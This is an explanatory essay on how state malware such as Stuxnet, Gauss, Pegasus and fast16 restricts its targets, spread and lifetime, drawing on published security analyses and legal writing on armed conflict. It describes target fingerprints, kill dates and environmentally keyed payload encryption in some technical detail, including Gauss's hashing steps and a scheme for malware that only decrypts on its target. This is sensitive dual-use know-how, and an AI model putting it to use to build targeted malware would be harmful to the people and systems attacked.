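# Kill dates, target checks and self-removal in state malware, and whether such limits could bound AI agents

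## What state malware is and why its designers limit it

State malware is malicious software that a government builds or uses for espionage or sabotage. A criminal can often profit from any machine his software reaches, but a government usually wants something narrower, such as the files of one ministry or the machinery of one plant. Every other infected computer adds to the risk of discovery. From 2010 onward, security researchers found code in several of these programs that restricts which equipment they can damage, uses counters to slow their spread, stops them after a set date, or erases them.

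The National Academies' *Technical and Operational Considerations in Cyberattack and Cyberexploitation* lists three things any intrusion needs: a vulnerability, access to that vulnerability and a payload. It compares them to parts of a filing cabinet break-in, where the vulnerability is a lock that is easy to pick, access is a path to the cabinet, and the payload is whatever the intruder does with the papers. In malware, the payload is the part that does the intended spying or damage, separate from the part that spreads the malware. A worm is malware that copies itself from one computer to another. Operators normally send orders and updates to infected machines from a computer called a command-and-control server. Spying and sabotage programs can differ only in their payloads, so a victim who finds one may not know at first which it is.

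### Natanz and the air gap

The best-documented case is Stuxnet, a worm that attacked the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. The plant separates uranium isotopes in gas centrifuges, which Iran ran in groups of 164 called cascades. Small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers (PLCs) operated the equipment around the centrifuges. According to Langner's *To kill a centrifuge*, a study of the code and the plant, one Siemens model handled the valves and pressure sensors of up to six cascades, or 984 centrifuges. The centrifuges were an old design and broke often, so Iran fitted each one with three fast valves, which cut a failing machine off from the gas while the rest kept running.

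The earliest known version of Stuxnet used those safety valves to attack the plant. Its payload recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop, so operators in the control room saw nothing wrong. Meanwhile, it closed valves at both ends of the cascade. Gas kept flowing in but could not get out, so the pressure on the rotors rose.

To do any of this, the code had to reach the PLCs, which were probably cut off from the outside. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* explains that engineers often program such controllers from Windows computers that have no connection to the internet or even to the plant's internal network. An air gap is the separation of a network from the internet. The dossier reconstructs how the worm might have crossed it, but labels the reconstruction speculation based on the code's features. In this account, someone, perhaps an unwitting contractor, brought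 an infected removable drive into the organization. The worm spread over the local network, then reached a computer that engineers used to program PLCs through another removable drive. From there it rewrote the code on the controller and hid the change.

A computer in that position could not receive commands, so the designers put everything the sabotage required into the worm itself. Even when the worm found an internet connection, its operators had little control over it. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues found in *Stuxnet 0.5* that the early version could only download new code and update itself. Infected machines passed updates to one another, so one new copy on a USB stick could update a whole isolated network. This was too slow to call off an attack in progress, and slow even for correcting a mistake. The designers therefore had to decide beforehand when the worm would strike, what it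 would leave alone and when it would stop, and write those decisions into its code.

### The programs and their makers

Stuxnet exists in two generations. The earlier one is Stuxnet 0.5. Its makers registered its command-and-control servers in November 2005. Somebody submitted a sample to a public malware-scanning service in November 2007, but no antivirus company understood it at the time. Symantec published an analysis of it in 2013, when it was the oldest known version. It spread only through infected project files for Step 7, the Siemens software engineers use to program PLCs.

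Stuxnet 1.x came in three known builds, compiled in June 2009, March 2010 and April 2010. These builds spread in many more ways and changed the speed of the centrifuge rotors instead of closing valves. Symantec traced 12,000 infections back to ten starting points in five organizations, all with a presence in Iran. The June 2009 build reached its first victim twelve hours after compilation. VirusBlokAda, a security company in Belarus, reported the worm on June 17, 2010. By the end of September, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60 percent of them in Iran.

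The damage Stuxnet did is less certain than press accounts of nearly a thousand wrecked centrifuges suggest. Langner cautions that no outsider knows how many controllers it infected, and that the problems at Natanz in 2009 could in theory have had another cause.

Three related cases, Duqu, Flame and Gauss, were espionage programs. Researchers in Budapest identified Duqu, which shared much of its code with Stuxnet, in 2011. Kaspersky Lab, a Russian security company, identified Flame in May 2012. Flame spread mainly on USB drives but could also pass itself off as a Windows update, and its operators could send a module to remove it from a machine. Gauss, which Kaspersky also described in 2012, carried an encrypted payload that analysts could not decrypt.

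No government has claimed any of these programs. The attribution of Stuxnet to the United States and Israel rests on press reports, chiefly in the New York Times, and on people who spoke from experience but showed no documents. Richard Clarke, who had served three presidents as counterterrorism chief, said in Smithsonian Magazine's *Richard Clarke on Who Was Behind the Stuxnet Attack* (2012) that the United States had carried out the attack, with perhaps a minor Israeli role. The White House told the magazine that it does not comment on classified intelligence matters. SC Magazine's *Symantec shows proof that Stuxnet has been striking since at least 2007* (2013) still said only that Stuxnet was believed to be a joint project of the two countries.

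Press reports also tied Flame to the two countries, and the code provides some evidence for this. McDonald and colleagues found that Stuxnet 0.5 was partly based on Flame's software platform, while later versions mostly used another. The two code bases differed enough to suggest separate teams of developers. The argument for linking Duqu and Gauss to the same countries is that Duqu resembles Stuxnet and Gauss resembles Flame. Shared code is good evidence that the makers had access to each other's work, but it does not show which government was responsible.

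### Motives for limits

Secrecy is the motive with the best evidence. The valve attack in the early version of Stuxnet could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges per controller by letting the pressure build until the gas turned solid, but the code monitored the centrifuges closely and stopped before that point. Langner thinks the attackers wanted to avoid a disaster that Iranian engineers would have investigated and traced to its cause. In his view, they aimed to strain the rotors so that they would fail early, though not necessarily during an attack. The National Academies observe that secrecy usually matters far less for an attack than for spying, but an attack that wears out equipment slowly needs it just as much as spying does. Secrecy is a weaker explanation for the later version, Stuxnet 1.x. Langner finds that version much less stealthy and speculates that by then its makers no longer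 cared much about detection.

It is harder to show that designers wanted to spare bystanders. Stuxnet sabotaged only machinery that matched its target, and a Lawfare commentary on the New York Times reporting found its precision more striking than its escape, because so little physical damage followed. But a worm that breaks nothing outside its target also attracts less attention, so the target check serves both purposes, and the code does not show why the designers included it. They certainly did not treat infection itself as a harm to avoid in every case. Symantec suggests that they may have accepted the infection of outside machines in order to reach an isolated computer.

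Designers also have reason to keep their code from others, because malware, unlike a missile that destroys itself on impact, leaves a copy with the victim. Clarke complained to Smithsonian Magazine that the United States had built its best cyberweapon and then given it to the world for free. The encrypted payload of Gauss is the clearest sign of a designer acting on this worry, though encryption also hides who the target was. Experts disagree about how realistic the worry is. The security researcher Dave Aitel argued in 2016 that nobody could point to a second Stuxnet made from the original code. Langner expects imitators to copy the tactics, which they could do without the code.

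Clarke is the main source for the argument that legal review led designers to limit state malware. He said Stuxnet had the feel of something "written by or governed by a team of Washington lawyers." He had sat through many meetings in which government lawyers reviewed proposals for covert action, and he said such lawyers want to limit the effects. He pointed to the checks that Stuxnet made before it acted and to its expiry date. Clarke was inferring this from experience, and did not say that he had seen a review of Stuxnet. An ABC News commentary of January 2011, Good Morning America's *Stuxnet beware cyber war boomerang*, drew the same conclusion, saying that such controls were very unusual among hackers but common in some countries' covert action programs. It added that the designers had taken the controls less seriously than the attack, a criticism that the later history of these limits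 often supports.

### What the law asks

The lawyers in Clarke's account were thinking of the law of armed conflict, also known as international humanitarian law. The two rules that matter most for malware are distinction and proportionality. Distinction requires an attacker to aim only at military targets, not at civilians or their property. Proportionality requires an attacker with a lawful target to estimate the harm to civilians and hold back if it would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage he expects.

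The estimate has to go beyond the computer under attack. *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026), a working paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, says that it must cover all reasonably foreseeable effects, direct and indirect, including harm to people who depend on the infrastructure for essential services. A related duty of precaution requires the attacker to take every feasible step to avoid or at least reduce that harm. This standard is demanding for malware because, as the National Academies note, small configuration details can change the outcome of a cyberattack and planners often cannot predict how effects will cascade.

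These rules bind the parties to an armed conflict, and it is doubtful how far they applied to the cases above. Clarke called Stuxnet a covert action under American law but acknowledged that the target country would see it as an act of war. Duqu, Flame and Gauss collected information, which is subject to different legal rules than destroying a machine. Their limits look more like tradecraft than legal compliance. Even for Stuxnet, we can say only that the limits resemble what a lawyer would have asked for.

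### Designs for a limited weapon

In *Limiting the Undesired Impact of Cyber Weapons* (2017), Steven Bellovin, Susan Landau and Herbert Lin tried to turn the legal idea into technical conditions. They call a weapon targetable if its users can direct it against explicitly designated targets and if its effects on those targets do as little harm as possible to systems the attacker did not designate. Malware that reaches exactly the right server meets the first condition but fails the second if a hospital depends on that server. They concluded that cyber weapons are not inherently indiscriminate, but that precise ones require hard technical work and a great deal of intelligence about the target.

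Aitel (2016), in *A Peer Review of the Latest Bellovin Paper on Cyber Weapons*, objected mainly to the draft's definition of a weapon. It covered any tool with a harmful payload and counted data theft as harm, so spying and sabotage fell under one heading. He asked whether Gauss is a weapon. He also doubted that "target" has the clear meaning that military planners expect. An operation against everyone who visits a certain website has a definite target, but nobody knows in advance how many people will visit, who they are or where they are. And if a weapon requires such specific knowledge of its victim, he saw little reason to worry so much about others reusing it.

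The objection about spying and sabotage is sound, and it matters for judging limits because a spying program that reaches the wrong computer does a different kind of harm from a program that wrecks the wrong pump. But it does not refute the two conditions in the case of sabotage. Aitel indirectly supports them by describing complex automated decisions about whom to attack as central to a modern toolkit, if only because operators want to stay hidden.

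*A Control Measure Framework to Limit Collateral Damage* (Raymond, Conti and colleagues, 2013) catalogs the means of meeting the two conditions. Its four authors, two at West Point and one at US Cyber Command, surveyed eighteen pieces of malware from 1982 to 2012 and sorted the controls they found by who makes the decision. Under passive control, the malware observes its surroundings and acts on logic already in its code. Under active control, an outside decision-maker sends commands or new code. Hybrid control combines the two, as when malware contacts its operators only after it has found a certain configuration. The authors also sorted controls into five "planes," the levels at which a designer can place them.

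| Plane | What it covers | Example of a control | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geographic | The place where the target stands | An insider carries the malware into the building | Active |
| Physical | Hardware and attached devices | Check the serial numbers of connected equipment | Mostly passive |
| Logical | Operating system, software, network settings | Check the date, the language or the network address | Mostly passive |
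| Cyber persona | Accounts and online identities | Check for a particular user ID or email address | Passive or active |
| Supervisory | The people and systems in command | Order the malware to start, stop or change targets | Active or hybrid |

An air gap rules out most controls that require a connection to the malware's operators. Once Stuxnet was inside an isolated network, its makers had to rely on passive controls, which Raymond and colleagues consider only as good as the intelligence used to design them. Flame exchanged data with its servers and took instructions from them, so its operators could still change what it did after releasing it.

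The framework lists possible controls but doesn't measure how often they work. The paper's historical account includes a famous failure, the Morris worm of 1988. The worm checked whether a computer already had a copy, but its author made it skip the check one time in seven so that defenders could not easily block it. He had misjudged how fast it would multiply, and it degraded much of the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. The paper also describes a drawback designers have to weigh, which is that a very specific check reveals the target to anyone who analyzes the malware and may give a clue to who built it.

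Red Cross advisers have suggested similar limits to protect civilians. *Avoiding civilian harm during military cyber operations* (Mačák and Lawson 2021), which followed a meeting of experts in January 2020, names three technical measures that states could consider. "System-fencing" keeps malware from executing unless it finds a precise match with the target system. "Geo-fencing" confines it to a specific range of IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines on a network. "Kill switches" disable it after a given time or on a remote command.

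Geo-fencing looks like the weakest of these. As Aitel pointed out, IP addresses change hands and can serve several people at once. Isolated networks all over the world also use the same private address ranges. The Red Cross's term "kill switch" covers two mechanisms with different weaknesses. A kill date, a calendar date after which malware stops some or all of its activity, works behind an air gap but depends on the computer's clock. A kill switch in the narrower sense is a signal or condition other than a date, and one that has to come from outside cannot reach an isolated machine.

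Mačák and Lawson also asked that commanders or operators keep enough control over autonomous cyber systems to make judgments that fit the situation. Stuxnet's makers could make such judgments only before release. By 2026 the ICRC was warning that states were integrating AI into their cyber operations and that greater autonomy could raise the risk of indiscriminate attacks. It asked governments to consider whether existing law provides enough protection or whether further limits are needed.

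Whatever their motive, designers can limit which target the payload acts on, how far the malware spreads, how long it runs and how it ends. They can restrict the target with a target fingerprint, the set of features malware checks to confirm that it has reached the system it was built for, or by encrypting the payload with a key that only the target's own features can supply. They can limit spread with counters and restrictions on how the malware copies itself. A kill date sets the same last day for every copy, while a default lifetime counts from the moment of infection and runs out unless operators extend it. At the end, the malware may stop running but stay on the disk, or it may delete itself and its traces, either on its own schedule or when somebody sends the order.

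## Checks that identify the target

Nobody can approve an attack behind an air gap as it starts, so the designers have to describe the target in terms that code can test on the spot, such as a model number, the number of connected devices or the speed of a motor. Stuxnet is the best case for studying this kind of target fingerprint because analysts have taken apart both generations, which identified their targets differently. Stuxnet 1.x checked the make and behavior of the machinery, while Stuxnet 0.5 checked the names that engineers had given to their valves and sensors.

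### Equipment and motor speed in Stuxnet 1.x

Stuxnet 1.x could affect a controller only from a computer that had Step 7, the Siemens engineering software. Step 7 exchanges code with controllers through a library file, which the worm replaced with its own version. The worm could then see which controllers an engineer connected and change the code passing between them and the computer. Computers without Step 7 could still spread the worm.

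Symantec found that on a machine with the software, a routine ran every 15 minutes and tested whatever controller it could reach. The controller had to be a 6ES7-315-2, a smaller model than the 417 that ran the safety valves at Natanz. The routine then checked that the data blocks where the controller records its hardware listed a CP 342-5, a module that connects the controller to Profibus, an industrial network for motors, sensors and similar devices.

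The fourth condition concerned frequency converters, power supplies that set a motor's speed by changing the frequency of the current. Each type of Profibus device has an identification number, and Stuxnet counted the devices that had either of two numbers. One number appears to belong to a converter from Fararo Paya, a company in Tehran, and the other belongs to a series from Vacon in Finland. The total had to be at least 33. The worm also compared the two counts, because it had one attack sequence for plants with more Vacon converters and another for plants with more from Fararo Paya.

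It is unclear why the designers chose 33. The attack code provided for up to six Profibus modules with 31 converters each, so 33 is slightly more than one module could serve. According to Langner, one controller of this type at Natanz drove the 164 motors of a cascade, one for each centrifuge. The check was therefore loose on size, since 33 is only about a fifth of that number.

Stuxnet installed its code on controllers that met these conditions, and the code then made a last check from the controller. It read the output frequency that the converters reported and looked for values between 807 and 1,210 hertz. (Some converters report in tenths of a hertz, so the code rescaled higher readings.) Langner puts the normal speed of Iran's centrifuges at 63,000 revolutions per minute, or 1,050 per second, which is inside the range. The speed check matters because frequency converters also run water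 systems, ventilation and gas pipelines. A plant with the right converters but slower motors would have had Stuxnet's code on its controllers without triggering the sabotage.

### The wait before the first attack

Even at the right speed, nothing happened at once. Once a minute, the code counted the matching reports and added them to a running total, but never more than 60 at a time. The total started at 1,187,136 and had to reach 2,299,104. At the full rate, the wait was

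(2,299,104 − 1,187,136) ÷ 60 = 1,111,968 ÷ 60 = 18,532.8 minutes,

or about 12.9 days. Symantec prints 12.8 days in one place and approximately 13 in another. A further two hours passed before the attack began.

The first attack raised the frequency to 1,410 hertz for fifteen minutes. Afterwards the total went back to zero instead of its original starting value, so the second wait was about twice as long, at 26.6 days (2,299,104 ÷ 60 minutes). The second attack took fifty minutes to slow the motors to 2 hertz and bring them back up to 1,064. The two attacks then alternated, with a wait of almost 27 days before each.

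The opening wait worked as a check because it required nearly two weeks of running at centrifuge speed, which a short test of the machinery would not have provided. The cap of 60 reports a minute made the check stricter, since six full modules could produce 186 a minute and without the cap the code would have reached its total in about four days. The delay probably also helped to hide the cause, because an engineer who connected an infected laptop to a controller would have seen no trouble with the centrifuges for almost two weeks.

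A controller could attack its motors without completing its own observation period. The worm's Windows component monitored every 315 controller on the same network, and when one began its attack, the component set a flag that started the others. This made the sabotage nearly simultaneous, which seems to have been the purpose. All the controllers concerned had already passed the equipment checks, so at a plant with identical cascades, skipping the wait made the targeting only slightly less precise. At a plant where two groups of the same converters did different work, a match in one group could have been enough to sabotage both.

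### Device labels in Stuxnet 0.5

The earlier version attacked the valves, so it had to match each valve to its centrifuge. Engineers who program a controller in Step 7 label every device, and the software stores each label with the device's memory address in a symbol table. McDonald and colleagues found that Stuxnet 0.5 read this table, using the labels to check whether it had reached the right plant and the addresses to direct its commands.

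An example label is PV-A21-8-160. PV stands for pressure valve and comes from a list of abbreviations that loosely follows a standard for piping diagrams. A21 is a cascade module, a group of up to 18 cascades. The 8 is the cascade within the module, and 160 is the centrifuge within the cascade. The worm accepted only modules A21 to A28, and public descriptions of Natanz had mentioned A24, A26 and A28.

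The example is simplified and would fail the detailed rules that McDonald and colleagues print, though it correctly shows what information a label had to contain and in what order. Under those rules, a cascade has either a letter from A to R or a two-digit number, and PV marks an auxiliary valve, numbered from 1 to 25. Valves on individual centrifuges have other abbreviations.

Some labels also gave the stage in which a centrifuge stood. Gas in a cascade passes through a series of stages, each made up of several centrifuges working side by side. The worm checked such labels against a list of fifteen stage sizes:

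| Stages | Centrifuges in each stage, in order | Subtotal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 2, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 22 |
| 6 to 10 | 10, 12, 16, 20, 24 | 82 |
| 11 to 15 | 20, 16, 12, 8, 4 | 60 |

The subtotals add up to 164, the number of centrifuges in a Natanz cascade. Gas enters at stage 10, the largest, and the stages shrink toward both ends. A label that placed a fifth centrifuge in stage 3 would have failed the check, because that stage has only four.

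The worm accepted centrifuge labels in three formats: the stage and the position within it, a single number below 164, or a number from 1 to 43 followed by a letter from A to D. The third format fits the floor plan Langner describes, in which a cascade has four lines of machines in 43 columns. If each stage takes up whole columns of four, the fifteen stages fill exactly 43 columns. The use of all three formats in the code suggests that its makers knew the plant's layout better than they knew how its engineers wrote labels, or that the labels varied.

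The worm counted matching labels, and Symantec explains that the count had to pass a threshold before the worm would write its attack code to the controller. A cascade had to have 163 or 164 centrifuge valves, between 2 and 25 auxiliary valves, and between 3 and 30 pressure sensors for its stages. Flow sensors, and pressure sensors on the individual centrifuges, were optional. The worm then rated each cascade by its configuration and selected the six highest-rated out of a possible 18 cascades. If an engineer later loaded a new program onto the controller, the worm discarded the result and examined the plant again.

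After that came a set of conditions on the running process. McDonald and colleagues list them:

- The auxiliary valves had to stay unchanged for 300 successive readings.
- Every cascade had to have run for at least three days or be out of service.
- At least one cascade had to have run for more than 35 days, or all of them together for more than 297.
- Between three and seven of the first 21 auxiliary valves had to have opened in the past two days.
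- Most pressure readings had to lie within an expected range.

This phase could take about 30 days. Unlike the single speed range in Stuxnet 1.x, these conditions describe how one particular plant normally operates.

### What the designers had to know

Writing these checks required information beyond what was in public documents. Symantec reasons that the attackers first needed the control system's schematics, because each controller has its own configuration. An insider may have stolen the schematics, or an early version of Stuxnet or another malicious program may have collected them. The attackers would then have needed a test installation with the same controllers, modules and attached devices. Symantec estimates that the whole process took five to ten core developers about six months, not counting testers and managers.

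Langner doubts that the attackers could have learned enough by spying on computers. The attack required knowledge of how the plant worked as a physical system, which network traffic and configuration files do not contain. He points out that a group of pressure sensors had the same numbers, 16 to 21, in the facility and in the attack code. He suggests that whoever provided the intelligence knew the plant in great detail.

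Knowledge of a target goes out of date. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and the number of stages in its cascades, and Langner concludes that either change would have made the valve attack useless. He thinks the attackers must have expected this. A mismatch could also have crashed the code and led Iranian engineers to find it. So a very detailed fingerprint protects bystanders but can easily stop matching the real target after routine rebuilding. Operators who cannot reach the malware may never learn that it has stopped working.

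The later version checked far fewer details of its target. It did not depend on labels or stage sizes, and a cascade with ten more or ten fewer centrifuges would probably still have passed. Its checks would have matched any site with enough of the same converters running at centrifuge speed. This breadth may have been deliberate. Langner suggests that the worm's new ability to copy itself could have carried it into secret enrichment sites that the attackers did not know about, where a test for modules A21 to A28 might well have failed. But this motive is speculative, and the designers may simply have wanted something that broke less often.

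Investigators also learned different amounts from the two fingerprints. In its 2011 dossier, Symantec knew all the conditions in Stuxnet 1.x, yet its summary described the target only as an industrial control system, probably in Iran, "such as a gas pipeline or power plant." The worm contained leftover code for the 417 controllers, which expected six groups of 164 devices. Langner considers that code by far the best forensic evidence of what Stuxnet was for, and he thinks leaving it in the worm was poor security by the attackers.

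### The unfinished code for 417 controllers

That leftover code is also the main exception to Stuxnet's reputation for precision. When the designers moved to attacking motor speeds, they kept much of the valve attack in the worm but left out the code that examined the plant's configuration and built the data block the attack relied on. Symantec identified the missing code once it could compare the worm with Stuxnet 0.5. Stuxnet 1.x therefore still had code that modified model 417 controllers, but no longer had the check that was supposed to run first.

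Symantec found that the routine started when somebody used an infected computer to update the program on a 417 controller. It called the missing function, which produced an error, and then continued as though the function had succeeded. It inserted a ten-byte record of unknown purpose into the controller's configuration data. It then copied its attack blocks to the controller without overwriting existing blocks, and added an empty routine for handling timing errors if the controller had none. The final step, which would have linked the attack blocks to the controller's main program, depended on the missing function, so the attack never ran.

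Symantec says in one passage that the worm never purposefully copied this code onto a controller, but its step-by-step account includes the copying. Symantec is clear, however, that the code for the 417, unlike the code for the 315 controllers, did not search the hardware records for specific values before it changed anything. Any controller of the 417 family would have qualified as a target, whatever machinery it ran. Langner describes the 417 as a top-of-the-line model for large automation tasks, so the weakest check applied to the kind of controller most likely to run a big installation.

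A second fault could have changed data that a plant was using. Whenever an engineer wrote a certain configuration block to a controller, the worm tried to alter three bytes in data block 8061. The code was written as if the worm had created that block, but it never had. If the plant's own engineers had used the same number, the worm would have changed their data, which Symantec warns could have disrupted the controller. This coincidence is unlikely at any one plant, though nobody has published an estimate of how many plants with 417 controllers the worm reached.

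These faults look like the result of switching off a large piece of code in a hurry, or of different people finishing the work, which would fit the signs that separate teams wrote the two generations. They do not show that the designers were indifferent to other plants. Still, a target check protects other plants only if it works in the released version, and here the makers removed the check but kept some of the actions it was meant to guard.

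### Damage outside Natanz

Neither Symantec nor Langner documents any physical damage outside Natanz. Symantec uses "collateral damage" to mean the infection of computers outside the target organizations, which it attributes to the worm's many ways of spreading. The owners of those computers had to find and remove the worm.

This absence of reports is good evidence against large-scale harm. Stuxnet was among the most closely studied programs of its time, and a plant operator who had lost equipment to it would have had strong reason to report the loss after the summer of 2010. The absence is weaker evidence against small faults. Symantec measured the outbreak by watching infected computers contact the command-and-control servers, which could not show what had happened on a controller. Three changed values there could have looked like an ordinary programming error, and an engineer who fixed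 it by reloading the program might never have looked for malware.

The checks for the 315 controllers were strict enough to make an accidental attack elsewhere very unlikely, and nobody has shown that one happened. There is no such assurance for the 417 code, whose safety depended partly on luck.

### Phone numbers as a substitute for nationality

A check can work exactly as written and still let through a case its designers wanted to exclude. Software cannot test for "an enrichment plant in Iran" or "an American official," so designers choose a measurable feature that usually accompanies it. The clearest example of this weakness is Pegasus, phone spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments. Unlike Stuxnet's fingerprint, which identified systems to attack, the feature Pegasus checks for identifies phones to leave alone.

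NSO has said that Pegasus cannot work on phones with US numbers, which begin with +1. In 2021 Apple warned a group of US State Department employees that someone had hacked their iPhones. In *NSO Group spyware used to hack State Department employees*, Suderman, Tucker and Bajak (2021) reported that there were 11, all located in Uganda, including foreign service officers and, it appears, some local Ugandan staff. *US State Department phones hacked with Israeli company spyware* (2021), a Reuters report published by Dawn, said there were at least nine, who were based in Uganda or worked on matters concerning it. Two of Reuters's sources said that the employees had foreign numbers without the US code.

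If both accounts are right, the block worked as designed, because it checked phone numbers and these were foreign. NSO presumably wanted to keep its customers from targeting Americans, or at least from getting into trouble with the American government. A country code is a reasonable way to identify Americans who are at home with a local phone contract, but it fails for diplomats, who live abroad for work. The two reports also describe the block differently. Reuters ties it to the country code, while Suderman and colleagues report a claim that the technology cannot hack phones based in the United States, which would depend on the phone's location.

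Two people told Reuters that the victims were easy to identify as government employees because they had linked email addresses ending in state.gov to their Apple accounts. A check for those addresses would have protected them, but not an official who had registered a private address. Adding another identifying feature to the check would close one gap and leave others, and a company that sells to dozens of governments cannot examine every target as closely as Stuxnet's makers examined one plant.

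Pegasus also differs from Stuxnet in that one organization wrote the limit and another chose the targets. NSO said that, if the allegations were true, its customers had committed a "blunt violation" of their contracts. By that account, the contracts prohibited uses that the software allowed. After reporters asked about the case, NSO shut off the customers who might have been involved. NSO also says that it does not run the command-and-control system and cannot see the data that customers collect. Researchers who track Pegasus dispute this and say they have found centralized control of operations after infection. If NSO is right, it had few ways to stop a customer besides the number check and the contract.

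The only evidence that the block exists is NSO's word. Nobody has publicly identified the attacker, and NSO at first told Reuters it had no indication that the attacker had used its tools. The Uganda case may also not have been the first of its kind. Suderman and colleagues called it the first known use of Pegasus against US government personnel, but Panagiotopoulos (2026), in *Will NSO’s US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?*, dates the use of NSO's technology against US officials to 2014.

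### fast16 and checks on a calculation

A much older sabotage tool came closer to checking for the activity its makers wanted to stop. SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) first described the tool, also called fast16, publicly in April 2026. It falsified the results of engineering simulations and did not attack equipment. Timestamps in its files date from the summer of 2005. Timestamps can be false, and those in Stuxnet 0.5 were unreliable, but fast16's central component does not run on Windows 7 or later, which fits an early date. The tool probably predates any known copy of Stuxnet, although the makers of Stuxnet 0.5 registered their servers only a few months after the date of fast16's timestamps.

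fast16's first two checks examined programs on the infected computer. It looked for program files that carried a trace of an Intel compiler, then searched them for particular sequences of instructions using 101 rules. SentinelOne ran these rules against a large collection of software from the period, and fewer than ten files matched two or more of them. The best matches were three engineering programs, LS-DYNA, PKPM and MOHID, used for crash tests, structural analysis and environmental modeling. At that point SentinelOne could not tell what fast16's makers were trying to achieve.

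Symantec's *Fast16*, which followed in May 2026, confirmed LS-DYNA as a target and added AUTODYN, another simulation program. It also described further checks that ran during the simulation. In two of the three tampering methods, the code first checked which mathematical model the user had selected, looking mainly for models of high explosives. It then waited until the simulated material passed a density of 30 grams per cubic centimeter. According to Symantec, uranium reaches that density only under the shock compression of an implosion device, a nuclear weapon in which explosives squeeze the core. Past that density, the code gradually reduced the calculated pressure.

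Engineers also use LS-DYNA to study car crashes, and a carmaker with an infected computer would have received correct results from such a run. The speed check in Stuxnet 1.x similarly left the targeted type of equipment alone if it was running at other speeds. The density check was harder to avoid than a check for valve names or a phone number, which a target can change, because a team cannot simulate the compression of a uranium core without simulating high densities. It was still a proxy, because it did not measure the purpose of the calculation, and a researcher with a peaceful reason to model the same conditions would also have received false numbers.

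The remaining method had a simpler condition. According to Symantec, the code cut the output to a tenth of its true value whenever an input value lay between 30 and 65, except on the first and sixteenth occasions. How precisely this condition identified the target depends on what other calculations could produce a number in that range.

As at Natanz, the makers had to keep their knowledge of the target current. The rules fall into nine or ten groups, each for a different build of the software, which suggests that somebody followed the target's updates over several years. One group for an older build appears after a group for a newer one. Symantec suggests that the users may have noticed strange results and gone back to the older build, and that the attackers then added rules for it.

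Other checks in fast16 had less to do with the target. It would not install if it found any of 18 security products, unless its operators overrode this check, and it copied itself only to machines on the local network. SentinelOne thinks it spread within the network because a scientist could otherwise have exposed the tampering by repeating the calculation on a clean computer in the same building.

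It is not established who made fast16. In *Fast16 Malware*, Schneier (2026) calls it almost certainly state-sponsored and probably American, and says its operators used it against Iran. One piece of evidence is a list of driver names that a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked in 2017. Operators at the US National Security Agency used the list to recognize other hacking tools on a computer they had entered, and the entry for fast16 read "nothing to see here." This suggests the agency knew of fast16 and did not want its operators to interfere with it, but an ally could have built it. Symantec does not name a country. It is also unclear how the people running the simulations reacted to the false results.

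The tool's purpose is better established than its origin, because its makers left the conditions it checks for readable in the code. More than twenty years after the tool was apparently written, Symantec could work out which calculations it was meant to spoil from a few model numbers and a density threshold.

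## Payloads encrypted so that only the target can open them

If a target check is written as an ordinary condition, anyone who gets a copy of the malware can read the condition, as Symantec did with fast16, and learn what the makers wanted to attack. They can also delete the condition, which leaves a payload that runs anywhere. Better intelligence about the target cannot fix this weakness. Stuxnet's checks were also readable. According to *Puzzle box* (Goodin 2013), the cryptographer Nate Lawson found them surprisingly crude for such an advanced weapon. Quarkslab (2012), a French security company, called Stuxnet "open source" because nothing in its code was hidden from anyone who captured it.

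The alternative is environmental keying, which encrypts the payload with a key derived from features of the target. Other computers can carry the malware but cannot decrypt the payload, because they lack the features needed to derive the key.

### A key that the program does not carry

*Environmental Key Generation towards Clueless Agents* (Riordan and Schneier, 1998) develops this method for mobile agents, which are programs that travel between computers to carry out tasks for their owners. In one example, an inventor wants a program to search a patent database without revealing her invention to the database's owner. Whoever runs a program can watch every step it takes, because it lacks the tamper-resistant hardware that protects secrets on a smart card. Riordan and Schneier therefore assumed an opponent who has the whole program, controls all its inputs and can give it false information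 about its surroundings.

Their solution uses two standard tools. A key is the value that a cipher needs to scramble data and unscramble it again. A hash function turns any input into a short value of fixed length. The same input always gives the same value, a small change in the input gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly work backward from the value to the input. The program observes some feature of its surroundings, N, such as the name of a computer, and applies this test:

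if H(H(N)) = M, then K = H(N)

Here H is the hash function, M is a value stored in the program, and K is the key. The makers know N, so they can calculate K, encrypt the payload with it and store only M. On the right computer, the program finds N, hashes it twice and gets M, which confirms that the first hash is K. On any other computer, it finds no value that produces M. An analyst can read M but would have to reverse the hash to get K.

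Riordan and Schneier also described a malicious use, a "directed virus" carrying instructions that it could decrypt only inside one company's network. Its author would learn the name of a machine on that network, perhaps from old mailing lists or the company's naming habits, and make the key from that name. The virus would then request the list of machine names on each network it reached and hash every entry.

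An analyst can still try to guess the name with a dictionary attack, hashing a long list of likely names and comparing each result with the value the program checks for. Riordan and Schneier's remedy was to make the key from several names. If the target network has 1,000 machines and the key needs three of their names in the right order, the virus has to try at most 1,000³ combinations, or one billion. An analyst who does not know which network is the target, and starts from 100 million names, may have to try up to 10²⁴.

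They also designed keys that a server would stop releasing after a chosen date. This would give malware an expiry date that nobody could edit out, but malware behind an air gap could never reach the server to get the key.

### How Gauss tested for its target

Gauss mainly stole information, including banking data, from computers in the Middle East. One of its modules, which the makers named Godel, carried an encrypted payload on USB sticks. Kaspersky's *The Mystery of the Encrypted Gauss Payload* sets out what the module did when it ran on a computer:

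1. It read the PATH variable, a list of folders in which Windows looks for programs, and split it into separate entries.
2. It added names from the Program Files folder, but only those whose first character comes after "z" in the Unicode character table.
3. It made every possible pair from the combined list and joined the two strings in each pair.
4. It appended a salt, in this case 16 fixed bytes stored in the module, and hashed the result with a function called MD5. It then hashed the output again 10,000 times.
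5. It compared the final value with one stored in the module, and stopped if no pair matched.

The filter in the second step rules out folder names that begin with an English letter or a digit, but admits those that begin with a symbol such as "~" or a letter from a script such as Arabic or Hebrew. Kaspersky concluded that the attackers were looking for one very specific program.

If a pair matched, Godel used the same two strings to make its keys. It joined them to a second salt and a counter, hashed the result as before, and derived a key for RC4, an older cipher. In short form, with ‖ for joining and h for MD5 applied 10,001 times:

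stored value = h(path ‖ folder ‖ salt 1)

key = a value derived from h(path ‖ folder ‖ salt 2 ‖ counter)

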